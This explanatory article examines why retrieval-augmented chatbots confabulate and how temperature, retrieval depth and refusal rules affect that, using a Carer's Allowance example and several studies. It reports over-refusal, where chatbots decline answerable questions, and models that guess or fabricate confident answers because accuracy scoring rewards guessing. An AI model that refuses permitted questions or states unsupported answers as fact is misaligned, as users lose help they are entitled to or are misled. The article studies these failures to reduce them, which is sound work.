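# Reducing confabulation in retrieval-augmented chatbots: temperature, retrieval depth and refusal rules

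## Why does a chatbot that reads sources still make things up?

In a chatbot built with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program searches a collection of documents for passages related to the user's question and gives them, with the question, to a large language model, which writes the reply. Patrick Lewis and colleagues named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020). They combined parametric memory, which is what a model learned in training and holds in its numerical weights, or parameters, with non-parametric memory, a store of text outside the model that its owners can read, correct and replace.

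Organisations adopt retrieval largely to stop language models from inventing things, but it does not fully succeed. A confabulation is a fluent statement that the chatbot presents as fact but the retrieved passages do not support. Most researchers call this "hallucination". Faithfulness is how well the passages support an answer, whether or not the answer is true. Developers commonly try to prevent confabulation by setting a low sampling temperature, retrieving only a few passages and instructing the chatbot to decline when the sources do not contain an answer. How much each measure can help depends on where in the process the confabulation starts.

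### From question to reply

A benefits office might run such a chatbot on documents about several disability benefits and Carer's Allowance, the main British benefit for people who look after a disabled, ill or older relative or friend. A carer asks how long they can go on holiday abroad and still get Carer's Allowance. Under the government guidance *Claiming benefits if you live, move or travel abroad*, a carer can take up to four weeks' holiday out of a 26-week period and carry on claiming, but that rule was left out of the office's collection. The collection does include the rule for Attendance Allowance, Disability Living Allowance for adults and Personal Independence Payment, which people can claim while abroad for up to 13 weeks.

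Before anyone asks a question, software cuts each document into passages, or "chunks". The team behind GOV.UK Chat, the British government's chatbot, splits pages along their headings (Government Digital Service, *Developing GOV.UK Chat*, 2026). This produces roughly 700,000 chunks from about 100,000 pages, according to *GOV.UK Chat*, the official record from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). An embedding model then converts each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. Barnett, Kurniawan and colleagues (2024) warn in *Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System* that overly small chunks leave some questions without an answer, while long ones bring in noise.

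When the carer's question arrives, the embedding model converts it to a vector too, and the program ranks the chunks by how close their vectors are to the question's. Many systems then reorder the best candidates with a second model or a set of weights. The top k chunks go into the prompt, where k is the retrieval depth. With k set to 3, the office's chatbot might retrieve three passages that are close to the subject but don't answer the question: the 13-week rule, the requirement for claimants to notify the office if they plan to be abroad for more than four weeks, and the limit on how much a carer may earn.

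The model now writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program draws one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The passages affect these probabilities, often strongly, but so does everything the model learned in training, and nothing in this process checks a finished sentence against the passages. After the words "you can keep your Carer's Allowance for up to", a number has to come next, and "13 weeks" appears a few lines earlier in the prompt. The carer may well read that she can stay away for 13 weeks, when the rule allows only four, in the same tone as a correct reply.

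### Where the process fails

In the carer's case, the collection doesn't contain the answer. Barnett and colleagues call this missing content, and they see the danger in questions that are related to the documents but not answered in them. An unrelated question, such as one about football, would probably match nothing. Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, describe a system that was asked how much a company had raised in December 2018. The passages covered 2018 but not fundraising, and the system replied that the company had raised nothing, rather than that the information was missing.

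Suppose the office restores the missing line. The question is now answerable, meaning that its answer is in the collection, but the passage still has to reach the prompt. It may rank fourth when k is 3, or drop out during reordering. Often the problem starts with how the documents were split into passages. Leung and colleagues asked their system why the Philippines is prone to typhoons, and retrieval missed the passage with the reason because it said "the country" instead of "the Philippines". Splitting can cause a related problem in benefit tables. In *Proposed benefit and pension rates 2026 to 2027*, the row for the Carer's Allowance earnings limit has two amounts, 196.00 and 204.00, and the years are in the column headings. If the row is separated from its headings, the chatbot can't tell which amount belongs to which year.

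In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) define a question and its passages as having sufficient context if and only if some answer is plausible given the information in the passages. Passages that are on topic but incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory do not qualify. For example, if the question is which country Ali lives in and the passage places him in Paris, the context is insufficient because there is also a Paris in Texas. A further sentence about his train to Marseille would make it sufficient. Applying this definition does not require knowing the right answer, so a program can do it while the chatbot is running. The definition also distinguishes whether a question is answerable from whether its context is sufficient. If retrieval misses the passage that matters, an answerable question has insufficient context, and the model gets the same prompt as if the passage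 had never existed.

Even with sufficient context, the model may ignore the evidence, distort it or stretch it too far (*EvidentialRAG*, 2026). *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) classifies unsupported passages that earlier annotators had missed. Most fall into a few recurring patterns: generalisation beyond the source, numerical or logical errors, inference stated as fact, and interference from prior knowledge. The benefits office's chatbot could make any of these errors. For example, it could turn a rule for three named benefits into a rule for "disability and carers' benefits", or a duty to notify the office of trips longer than four weeks into a right to four weeks' holiday. The holiday claim happens to resemble the real rule, but it does not follow from the passage.

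Interference from prior knowledge comes from parametric memory, which is what the model learned in training and stores in its weights. A model that met the government's guidance in training may produce the four-week rule although no retrieved passage contains it. Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) call this parametric leakage in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*. (They are from CustomGPT.ai, which sells one of the products they compare.) According to DSIT, the prompt of GOV.UK Chat instructs the model to disregard its training data, but an instruction doesn't change the weights. Parametric memory causes trouble when it supplies the rule itself, but a builder wouldn't want to remove it altogether, because the model needs it to understand English or to work out that a trip from 1 March to 10 April lasts longer than four weeks. Joren and colleagues allow for this need. In their account, the ideal model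 answers when the passages and its parametric knowledge together contain enough information, and otherwise abstains or asks for more.

The retrieved passage can also be wrong. The earnings limit for Carer's Allowance rose from £196 to £204 a week in April 2026, according to Carers UK's *Don't miss out*. If the office never replaced its old page, retrieval can find the best match and the model can copy it exactly, but the carer will still get last year's figure. Leung and colleagues reasonably leave faults in the documents out of their classification, which covers errors that arise inside the system.

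These failures often occur together, because a badly split source causes a retrieval miss and the model then fills in the missing information. Leung and colleagues labelled errors by hand and attributed each one to the earliest stage that had gone wrong.

### Unsupported is not the same as false

In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) propose that a source P supports a statement s if an ordinary listener would agree to the sentence "According to P, s". The source need not contain the statement word for word. For example, a passage that gives George Harrison's birth date as 25 February 1943 and the release of his first solo album as November 1968 supports a chatbot's statement that he was 25 when the album came out. The test deliberately ignores whether the source is right.

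Support and truth can therefore come apart in both directions, as four possible replies from the benefits office show.

| Question | Passage in the prompt | Reply | Do the passages support it? | Is it true in late 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much can I earn? | Current page, £204 | £204 a week | Yes | Yes |
| How much can I earn? | Old, undated page, £196 | £196 a week | Yes | No |
| How long can I holiday abroad? | 13-week rule for other benefits | Up to 4 weeks in 26 | No | Yes |
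| How long can I holiday abroad? | 13-week rule for other benefits | Up to 13 weeks | No | No |

Both holiday replies are confabulations, including the correct one. The £196 reply is false but faithful to its source page, so fixing it requires a better page.

Researchers have disagreed about whether a true answer should count as a fault when the sources don't support it. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, studied programs that summarise news articles. One program correctly added the year 2016 to a London mayoral election that the article had left undated. The researchers called such additions factual hallucinations and were willing to accept them where they improved the summary. A benefits office has reason to be stricter. According to do Rosario and colleagues, an ungrounded answer becomes a confident fabrication whenever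 the model's memory lacks the right one, so a correct answer from memory doesn't mean the next will be correct. The model's memory also goes out of date. A model whose training data ended in early 2025 could not have learned the £204 limit, and if it gets the figure wrong from memory, the office has no source page to correct.

Studies define hallucination so differently that their numbers are hard to compare. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, separates factuality hallucinations, which conflict with world knowledge, from faithfulness hallucinations, which conflict with the input or go beyond it. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, note that some benchmarks target factuality and others faithfulness, and that faithfulness is often the intended target in retrieval tasks. The public guidance in *About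 GOV.UK Chat* describes hallucination as confidently providing false information, which fits the £196 reply but not the four-week one. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, calls an accuracy score "faithfulness".

### What the three settings could reach

Temperature is a number that sharpens or flattens the model's probabilities for the next token before the program draws one. At a low temperature, the program nearly always takes the most probable token, and Roig describes a setting of zero as the conventional wisdom for factual work. Temperature acts only while the model is writing. In principle, a low temperature prevents the program from drawing a different word when the supported one is most likely. But if "13" is already the most likely number, a low temperature only means that the carer gets the wrong answer more consistently.

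Retrieval depth acts one step earlier. Raising k could bring in the passage that ranked fourth, while lowering it could remove loosely related passages that the model might misread. Neither change can add a rule to the collection, and in the carer's case the 13-week passage might well rank first, so it would stay in the prompt even with k at 1. Top-k sampling is a separate setting of the language model that restricts each draw to the k most probable tokens. Retrieval depth and this setting are both called "top-k", and a builder who lowers the wrong one will leave the number of passages unchanged.

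A refusal rule is an instruction in the prompt to decline when the retrieved passages do not support an answer. In theory it covers the most cases, since it applies both when the collection lacks the needed information and when retrieval misses it, and it forbids the model from filling the gap from parametric memory. But the model has to recognise the gap by reading the passages, and misreading them is already a source of errors. A model that misreads the 13-week rule as including Carer's Allowance will still answer. The refusal rule also does not prevent an answer based on the outdated £196 page, because that page does support the answer.

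Declining questions also lowers coverage, the share of all questions that the chatbot attempts to answer. Joren and colleagues use the word in this sense, while Do Rosario and colleagues use it for whether the document collection contains an answer. A chatbot that declined everything would never confabulate, but its coverage would be zero. Nothing is lost when the chatbot declines a question that the sources don't answer, such as the carer's question while the four-week rule is missing. Declining a question that the sources do answer is called an over-refusal. When the guidance holds no complete answer, the Government Digital Service's GOV.UK Chat gives a partial one instead of declining outright, and directs the user to the most relevant guidance available.

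## How can confabulation and coverage be measured together?

A useful test counts declined questions as well as wrong answers, because a chatbot that declines every question never confabulates. The test also needs some questions whose answers aren't in the documents.

### Outcomes and rates

Each question in such a test is either answerable from the collection or not, and the chatbot answers correctly, answers wrongly or declines. Any answer to an unanswerable question counts as wrong, even if it happens to be true, like the carer's four-week holiday rule. This leaves five possible outcomes, which the table shows for two invented systems given the same 1,000 questions.

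| Question | Outcome | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable (800) | Right answer | 720 | 608 |
| Answerable (800) | Wrong answer | 80 | 32 |
| Answerable (800) | Declined (over-refusal) | 0 | 160 |
| Unanswerable (200) | Answered (counts as wrong) | 200 | 20 |
| Unanswerable (200) | Declined | 0 | 180 |

Four rates describe the trade between errors and useful answers.

| Measure | Calculation | System A | System B |
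|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Questions attempted ÷ all questions | 100% | 66% |
| Error rate among answers | Wrong or unsupported answers ÷ questions attempted | 28% | 7.9% |
| Over-refusal rate | Answerable questions declined ÷ all answerable questions | 0% | 20% |
| Rate of answering unanswerable questions | Unanswerable questions attempted ÷ all unanswerable questions | 100% | 10% |

System B's 52 wrong answers are 5.2% of all questions but 7.9% of the answers it gave, and the higher figure is the relevant one for a carer who has just received an answer. Dividing by all questions makes a chatbot look more reliable whenever it declines more questions, even if its answers are no better.

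The error rate among answers also depends on the share of test questions that are unanswerable. With only the 800 answerable questions, the error rate would be 10% for A and 5% for B, and A would look more useful because it gets 90% of them right, compared with 76% for B. If half the questions were unanswerable and both systems behaved as before, the error rates would be 55% for A and about 16% for B. The over-refusal rate and the rate of answering unanswerable questions don't shift with the mix, so a builder can more safely expect them to hold in an office where the mix differs from the test.

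Real replies don't always fit the table. Khoeurn, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *MARO*, compared a plain retrieval chatbot with a multi-agent system, in which several language-model agents plan, retrieve, draft and check. They used 100 questions about Korean regional policy reports, ten of them unanswerable. One of the ten asked for the city of Cheongju's 2024 budget for an on-demand bus service. The multi-agent system replied that the material didn't give the figure, then described general bus subsidies from 2019 and 2020. The researchers coded such replies as hedges. Over three runs, the system hedged on seven to nine of the ten unanswerable questions, answered the others outright and never simply declined. Its rate of answering unanswerable questions is 10% to 30% if a hedge counts as declining, and 100% if it counts as answering. Khoeurn and colleagues recommend counting hedges separately,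 since a figure for the wrong year can mislead a reader as much as a confident error.

The plain chatbot, whose prompt contained a refusal rule, declined all ten unanswerable questions in every run. It also declined 18 or 19 of the 90 answerable ones, an over-refusal rate of 20% to 21%. In about half of these over-refusals, the program had retrieved at least one passage that the researchers had marked as evidence, and Khoeurn and colleagues attribute those cases to the strict instruction. That may overstate the instruction's role, because the program had retrieved all the marked evidence in only one case per run. When the prompt lacks some of the evidence, the model's refusal can be sensible even though the system as a whole has over-refused, and a builder can't tell from the rate alone whether to change the refusal rule or the search.

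### The risk-coverage curve

Some systems attach a confidence score to each answer. The builder then sets a threshold, and the program shows the answers that reach it and declines the rest. *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (2020) describes the standard way to evaluate such a system, the risk-coverage curve. "Risk" here means the error rate among answers. If N is the number of questions and N(τ) is the number whose confidence is at least the threshold τ, then

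coverage(τ) = N(τ) ÷ N

risk(τ) = wrong answers with confidence of at least τ ÷ N(τ)

The tester calculates both for many thresholds and plots risk against coverage. Lowering the threshold raises coverage and usually raises risk too.

Suppose that system B is system A with its 340 least confident answers withheld. The two systems are then points on the same curve, one at 100% coverage with 28% errors and the other at 66% coverage with 7.9% errors. If the confidence scores were worthless, system B would withhold right and wrong answers at about the same rate, and its error rate would stay near 28% however many it withheld. If the scores were perfect, it would withhold the 280 wrong answers first and reach zero errors at 72% coverage. The actual scores are clearly useful, but system B still withholds 112 right answers and gives 52 wrong ones.

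A common summary is the area under the curve, where lower is better. It averages over every threshold, including many that no office would choose. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), which applies the method to scientific claims, therefore also reports the risk at 80% and 90% coverage. *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* reports the highest coverage possible at a given risk, which suits an office that has decided how many wrong answers it can tolerate.

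The low-coverage end of the curve should be read cautiously because few answers remain there. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) advises against interpreting risk estimates based on fewer than 50 answers.

A refusal rule written into the prompt has no threshold to adjust, so testing it gives a single point on a plot of confabulation against coverage. A builder can add points by rewording the rule, or get a whole curve by varying the threshold on a separate score, such as one computed from the model's own signals.

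### Putting a price on wrong answers

The curve shows which combinations of coverage and error are available. To choose one, the builder has to decide how much harm a wrong answer does compared with the good of a right one. Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses k points and declining scores 0. The k in this formula has nothing to do with retrieval depth. The two invented systems then score

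A = 720 − 280k

B = 608 − 52k

Replacing A with B loses 112 right answers and avoids 228 wrong ones, so B scores higher when 228k is greater than 112, or when k is above about 0.49. B is therefore the better choice even if a wrong answer does only half as much harm as a right answer does good. When k is above about 2.6, A scores below zero, and the office would do better with no chatbot than with A. B scores above zero until k reaches about 11.7.

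The same scoring produces a rule for single questions. If the chatbot's answer has probability p of being right, answering earns p − k(1 − p) on average, while declining earns 0. Answering is worthwhile if

p − k(1 − p) ≥ 0, which rearranges to p ≥ k/(k + 1)

A chatbot should therefore answer only if its confidence is at least k/(k + 1). The threshold is 50% when k is 1, 80% when k is 4 and 90% when k is 9. The rule also explains the 0.49, because 112 of the 340 answers that B withheld (33%) were right, and k/(k + 1) is 33% when k is about 0.49.

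The rule assumes that the chatbot's reported confidence matches how often it is right. A model that is right 60% of the time when it reports 90% will answer far too often. The scoring also assumes that refusals lose no points. If each refusal loses d points, say for the time the user spends waiting on the telephone, the threshold falls to (k − d)/(k + 1). With k at 4 and d at 0.5, it falls from 80% to 70%. Penalizing refusals also changes the comparison of the two systems. With d at 0.5, B loses points for 340 refusals and beats A only if k exceeds about 1.24.

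A single k also treats all errors alike. A carer who is told that the earnings limit is £196 instead of £204 might lose a few hours' work, while one who is told that they can spend 13 weeks abroad might lose the benefit. An office could set a different k for each topic, but it would then need enough test questions on each.

### Why accuracy rewards guessing

If k is zero, so is the threshold, and a chatbot should answer every question however unsure it is. Ordinary accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, sets k to zero because a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that such scoring helps hallucination persist. They prove that, whatever a model's beliefs about a question, some answer has a higher expected score than declining, because at least one possible answer has some chance of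 being right and declining always scores zero. Developers tune and select models by their scores, so they end up favouring models that guess. Of the ten influential benchmarks the researchers examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty and one gave partial credit.

Retrieval doesn't remove the incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues point out that their proof holds for any language model, and that guessing still has a higher expected score than not answering whenever the search finds nothing conclusive.

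Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, most of them from OpenAI, compare two OpenAI models in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026). They use SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, was right on 20.6% of the questions and wrong on 76.8%. GPT-5-mini was right on 16.0% and wrong on 20.8%, and declined the rest. Accuracy alone ranks o4-mini first, but even a small penalty for errors reverses the ranking. If a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses k points and declining scores zero, GPT-5-mini scores higher once k exceeds about 0.08.

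A developer who judges by accuracy may also reject a safeguard that works. The 2026 paper tests one on four frontier models. Each model answers twice and then checks whether its two answers agree, and the program declines to answer if they don't. This reduced wrong answers for all four models, but also right ones. Accuracy for Google's Gemini 3 Pro fell from 0.71 to 0.61, while its score with a penalty of 1 per wrong answer rose from 0.43 to 0.52.

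Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question itself, so that a model can adjust to it. (The 2025 paper pairs a 75% threshold with a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3, the figure used in the later version.) The four models declined more often as the stated threshold rose, but still not often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all of them scored below zero without the safeguard, which is worse than a program that declined every question would have scored.

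The proof shows what a model should do to maximise its score, but not how much of the confabulation in current chatbots comes from this incentive. The experiments also tested models without a document collection. Builders can still make the same mistake on a smaller scale. If they compare prompts or retrieval depths by accuracy alone, they will tend to choose the version that guesses most.

### A test of three commercial products

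Do Rosario and colleagues applied penalty scoring to three commercial retrieval products in August 2026. They took 1,000 short factual questions from SimpleQA-Verified, a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, and collected one web document for each. They loaded all the documents into products from OpenAI, Google and CustomGPT.ai and asked every question three times. A right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 4, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 80%. The products received no information about the scoring, so the test measured how readily they decline to answer as sold.

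Eighteen of the documents turned out not to contain the answer to their question. The researchers kept these questions as "knowledge-gap canaries" and penalised any answer to them, even a true one. They asked each question three times, which gave 54 trials for each product.

The products were similarly accurate when they answered (97.0% to 98.0%), but they differed widely in how often they answered unanswerable questions (16.7% to 98.1% of trials). The error and over-refusal rates in the table are calculated from the published counts, with every answer to an unanswerable question counted as wrong.

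| Product | Coverage | Error rate among answers | Over-refusal rate | Unanswerable questions answered | Score per question (k = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 96.7% | 2.2% | 2% | 22.2% | 0.862 |
| Google Gemini | 99.8% | 4.1% | 0.1% | 98.1% | 0.793 |
| CustomGPT.ai | 88.9% | 2.7% | 10% | 16.7% | 0.767 |

Even the 4.1% looks low for Gemini, which answered 53 of 54 unanswerable trials, because such questions made up only 1.8% of the test. If they made up a fifth, as in the invented case, and each product behaved as it did here, about 22% of Gemini's answers would be wrong or unsupported, compared with about 7% of CustomGPT.ai's.

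The size of the penalty affects the ranking too. OpenAI's product came first at every penalty from 1 to 9. Gemini was second at a penalty of 1 and last at 9, and CustomGPT.ai overtook it between 5 and 6. At the chosen penalty of 4, the difference between Gemini and CustomGPT.ai could easily be due to chance.

Do Rosario and colleagues traced some of these results to retrieval. Of CustomGPT.ai's 289 over-refusals, 258 came when its search had returned no citations. Nearly all of its wrong answers to answerable questions cited sources, so a citation does not guarantee that an answer is supported.

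One reason for caution is that the authors work for CustomGPT.ai, whose product had the lowest rate of answering unanswerable questions. However, their product doesn't have the best overall score, and they released the code, replies and judges' votes for others to check. Another reason is that the prompts were unequal. The OpenAI and Gemini products were instructed to rely on the documents and decline otherwise, while CustomGPT.ai's wasn't, because its platform accepts no such message with each request. The authors discovered this only afterwards. The difference probably put their own product at a disadvantage, but it means the refusal rates compare two instructed products with an uninstructed one.

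The small number of unanswerable questions is a bigger problem. The published 95% confidence interval for CustomGPT.ai's 16.7% runs from 9.0% to 28.7%, but it treats 54 trials as independent when they are 18 questions asked three times each. Counting each question once, three out of 18 gives an interval of roughly 6% to 39%. CustomGPT.ai's product answered about three of the 18 and OpenAI's about four, a difference that could easily be chance. Gemini's gap from both is far too large to be chance.

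The 18 questions also weren't typical of a private collection. They concern public facts, and 33 of Gemini's 53 answers to them were true. A model answering from memory is likely to do worse on an office's own rules. Kalai and colleagues find in their analysis of training that if 20% of the facts of a given kind appear only once in the training text, a model that has completed only its first stage of training should get at least about 20% of facts of that kind wrong. Although do Rosario and colleagues expect that a product that never declines would fabricate answers from private documents, they didn't test this.

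### Errors in automatic marking

In large tests, another language model, called a judge, usually decides whether each answer is right. Do Rosario and colleagues used three judges, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and took the majority verdict. The judges were unanimous in 98.9% of 11,080 gradings. That is reassuring for short questions with one agreed answer, although each judge came from the same model family as one of the products. In one repeat, some gradings initially had only two votes, and adding the missing votes changed 12 grades, ten of them in CustomGPT.ai's favour.

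Recognising a refusal can be harder than recognising a right answer. In the Korean study, the judge agreed with the human verdict on whether a reply had properly declined in only 45 of 80 cases. A fixed rule that looked for a standard refusal phrase in a short reply agreed in 67. During trial runs by do Rosario and colleagues, the program that identified refusals failed without warning. If they had not caught this, its fallback would have marked every refusal as a wrong answer.

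Judges also react to things other than the answer. Khoeurn and colleagues submitted the same 100 answers twice, with and without the record of a verification step. Five answers received different correctness marks, all higher with the record. Human marking is also an imperfect standard, since pairs of reviewers in the same study gave the same correctness mark only 50.8% of the time.

If a tester knows how often a judge errs, a formula can correct the result. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses the judge's sensitivity, the share of right answers that it accepts, and its specificity, the share of wrong answers that it rejects:

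true accuracy = (judged accuracy + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge accepts 95% of right answers and rejects 80% of wrong ones. It would report an error rate among answers of 26% for system A, whose true rate is 28%, and 10.9% for system B, whose true rate is 7.9%. The judge understates A's error rate and overstates B's because A has more wrong answers to accept by mistake and B has more right ones to reject by mistake. The judge accepts 89.1% of B's answers, so B's true share of right answers is (0.891 + 0.80 − 1) ÷ (0.95 + 0.80 − 1), or 0.921.

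To estimate sensitivity and specificity, people have to mark a sample of the same answers by hand. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the corrected figures become unstable if this sample is small, and that using one sample for several systems can mislead if the judge's errors differ between them. The judge's errors could easily differ between A and B, because most of A's wrong answers are replies to unanswerable questions, while most of B's are mistakes on answerable ones, and a judge may be better at spotting one kind than the other.

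### What a clean result proves

A chatbot can make no errors on a test and still have a fairly high true error rate. If it answers unanswerable questions at a true rate p, the chance that it declines n independent ones in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. After such a run, the 95% upper confidence limit on p is the value that makes this chance 5%. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the limit is close to 3/n when n is reasonably large. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

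| Questions tested, with no errors | True error rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% (the rule gives 30%) |
| 18 | 15% (the rule gives 17%) |
| 50 | 6% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

The plain chatbot in the Korean study declined all ten unanswerable questions, but Khoeurn and colleagues, using a slightly different method, calculate that its true rate of answering them could still be 28%. The same arithmetic applies to tests of medical chatbots, such as a Japanese study of chatbots for cancer information. It also explains the advice to ignore risk estimates based on fewer than 50 answers, since even 50 answers with no errors are compatible with an error rate of 6%.

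An office that wants to show that its chatbot answers fewer than 1% of unanswerable questions therefore needs to test it on about 300 of them and see no failures. The questions have to be different from one another and should resemble those its users ask. Asking the same 18 questions 17 times would produce 306 replies but test only 18 gaps in the documents.

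## Does a lower temperature reduce confabulation?

In theory, a lower temperature prevents only the confabulations caused by chance in sampling. In experiments with documents, changing the temperature has usually had a small effect on how often models confabulate, while changing the model has had a very large effect. Several leading developers have removed the temperature setting from their newer models.

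### How temperature changes the draw

Before each draw, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, or logit. The softmax function then converts these scores into probabilities. If zᵢ is the score of token i and T is the temperature, the probability of drawing token i is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ ÷ T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ ÷ T)

The sum covers every token in the vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to 1. Dividing the scores by a small T widens the gaps between them, and the exponential function turns these into much larger differences in probability.

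Suppose the benefits office has restored the four-week rule, and the prompt now contains it alongside the 13-week rule for other benefits. The reply has reached the words "you can keep your Carer's Allowance for up to". For simplicity, assume only three numbers can come next. The model scores "4" at 2, "13" at 1 and "26" at 0.

| Temperature | "4" (score 2) | "13" (score 1) | "26" (score 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
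| 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 0.2 | 99.3% | 0.7% | less than 0.01% |

At a temperature of 1, the exponentials of the three scores are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1. They add up to 11.11, so the share of "4" is 66.5%. At 0.2, the scores become 10, 5 and 0, and the share of "4" rises to 99.3%. If 1,000 carers asked the question, about 335 would get a wrong number at a temperature of 1 and about seven at 0.2. At a temperature of zero, the formula would divide by zero, so programs take the highest-scoring token every time, which is called greedy decoding.

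The benefit of a lower temperature depends on the gap between the scores of the two most likely tokens. At temperature T, the top token is exp(gap ÷ T) times as likely as the runner-up. With a gap of 1, that is 2.7 times at a temperature of 1 and 148 times at 0.2. With a gap of 10, the top token is already about 22,000 times as likely at a temperature of 1, so lowering the temperature has almost no benefit. The gap may well be that wide when a capable model has a passage that states the rule plainly.

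Small risks add up over a long reply. If each of 100 tokens has a 0.1% chance of being a harmful stray token, about 9.5% of replies will contain at least one. When the choice is between two tokens, halving the temperature squares the odds, so a chance of one in a thousand becomes about one in a million. Only about 0.01% of replies would contain a stray token.

### When the unsupported word leads

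If the model misreads the passages and the scores for "4" and "13" are swapped, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.2 raises the probability of the wrong answer, "13", from 66.5% to 99.3%. Of 1,000 carers, about 245 would get the right answer at a temperature of 1, and about seven would at 0.2.

With these invented scores, the lower temperature reduces total wrong answers only if the supported number scores highest on more than about 42% of such questions. A model that reads well should easily exceed that percentage when the sources are good, but misleading or damaged passages make the unsupported word score highest more often.

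When a chatbot repeats the same error, a developer can reproduce the wrong reply and trace it to a passage, which is difficult if the reply changes each time. But a tester who asks the question five times and gets "13 weeks" each time may take the agreement as a sign that the answer is right.

Temperature can also change how often a chatbot declines, because it acts on single tokens and a refusal can start with several different ones. Suppose the collection doesn't contain the answer, and the model gives a probability of 40% to "You", which begins an invented answer. The other 60% is on refusals that begin with "Unfortunately" (25%), "The" (20%) or "I" (15%). At a temperature of 1, the chatbot declines 60% of the time. At 0.2 it starts with "You" about 88% of the time, and at zero it always does. If refusals all start with one standard phrase and answers start in many different ways, a lower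 temperature makes the chatbot decline more often. It is therefore impossible to tell from theory alone whether a low temperature raises or lowers the number of unsupported answers.

### A test on 35 models

In March 2026, Roig, of the company Kamiwaza AI, published a test of 35 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run. The test uses a method called RIKER, in which a program fills a database with facts about a simulated world, then uses templates to write documents from the database, along with questions about them. The database contains the right answer to every question, so the program can mark replies without a human or another language model. The models also can't have memorised the answers in training.

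Each model read documents totalling about 32,000 tokens. Roig repeated the test with 128,000 tokens on the 26 models that could handle prompts of that length, and with 200,000 tokens on the 11 that could. The documents went straight into the prompt, so search quality could not affect the answers. Every model answered at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0, with eight runs at each setting. In all, the models processed about 172 billion tokens.

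Some questions were about a fact in one document, and others required the model to count, add up or compare facts from several. A third group, the trap questions, were about people or things that appear nowhere in the documents, or about a detail missing from a particular document. Roig's fabrication rate is the error rate on these trap questions, so it closely matches how often the model answers unanswerable questions.

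The table gives the lowest fabrication rate that each of nine models reached at any temperature. A dash means that Roig did not test the model at that length.

| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.2% | 3.2% | – |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.0% | 13.8% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B-A3B | 7.0% | 8.0% | 10.3% |
| Qwen3 235B-A22B | 19.8% | 22.1% | 33.2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 26.5% | 30.6% | – |
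| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.1% | 38.8% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.0% | 32.2% | – |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.5% | 56.7% | – |
| Granite 4.0 H Tiny | 78.3% | 85.8% | – |

At the shortest length, the median model fabricated answers to about 26% of the traps, and only seven of the 35 models stayed below 10%. Model size did not reliably predict the fabrication rate, since Llama 3.1 70B did worse than both the 8-billion and the 405-billion-parameter versions. Models that were about equally good at finding facts also differed widely in how often they fabricated. GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B answered 91% and 90% of the single-document questions correctly at their best settings, but their lowest fabrication rates were 3.4% and 49.5%. Roig suggests that developers of the better models trained them specifically to resist fabrication, which is plausible but can't be checked from the test results.

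Longer prompts usually increased fabrication. From 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, the lowest fabrication rate rose for 19 of the 26 models and fell for seven. No model stayed below 10% at 200,000 tokens, but this overstates the change, because only two of the seven models that had stayed below 10% at the shortest length were tested at the longest. The 11 models tested at all three lengths give a fairer comparison. Their median rate was 23% at 32,000 tokens and 22% at 128,000, then rose to 41% at 200,000.

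A chatbot that retrieves three or five short passages sends a far shorter prompt than any Roig tested. Roig's results on length apply most directly to systems that put whole collections into the prompt, and they don't show what happens when retrieval depth goes from three passages to ten.

### Does a higher temperature reduce fabrication?

Temperature mattered much less than the choice of model. At 32,000 tokens, overall accuracy differed by more than 72 percentage points between the worst model (24.8%) and the best (97.4%), but typically by about 2 points between a single model's best and worst temperatures. That difference reached 8.8 points for Llama 3.2 3B. At 200,000 tokens, most differences between temperatures were below 2 points. Accuracy on questions that combined several documents was more sensitive to temperature, varying by up to 11.9 points.

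A temperature of zero gave the highest overall accuracy in 54 of 90 combinations of model, prompt length and hardware. But it gave the lowest fabrication rate in 42 (47%), while one of the three higher temperatures did so in the other 48 (53%). Roig concludes that higher temperatures reduce fabrication for most models, and that setting the temperature to zero can therefore increase hallucination.

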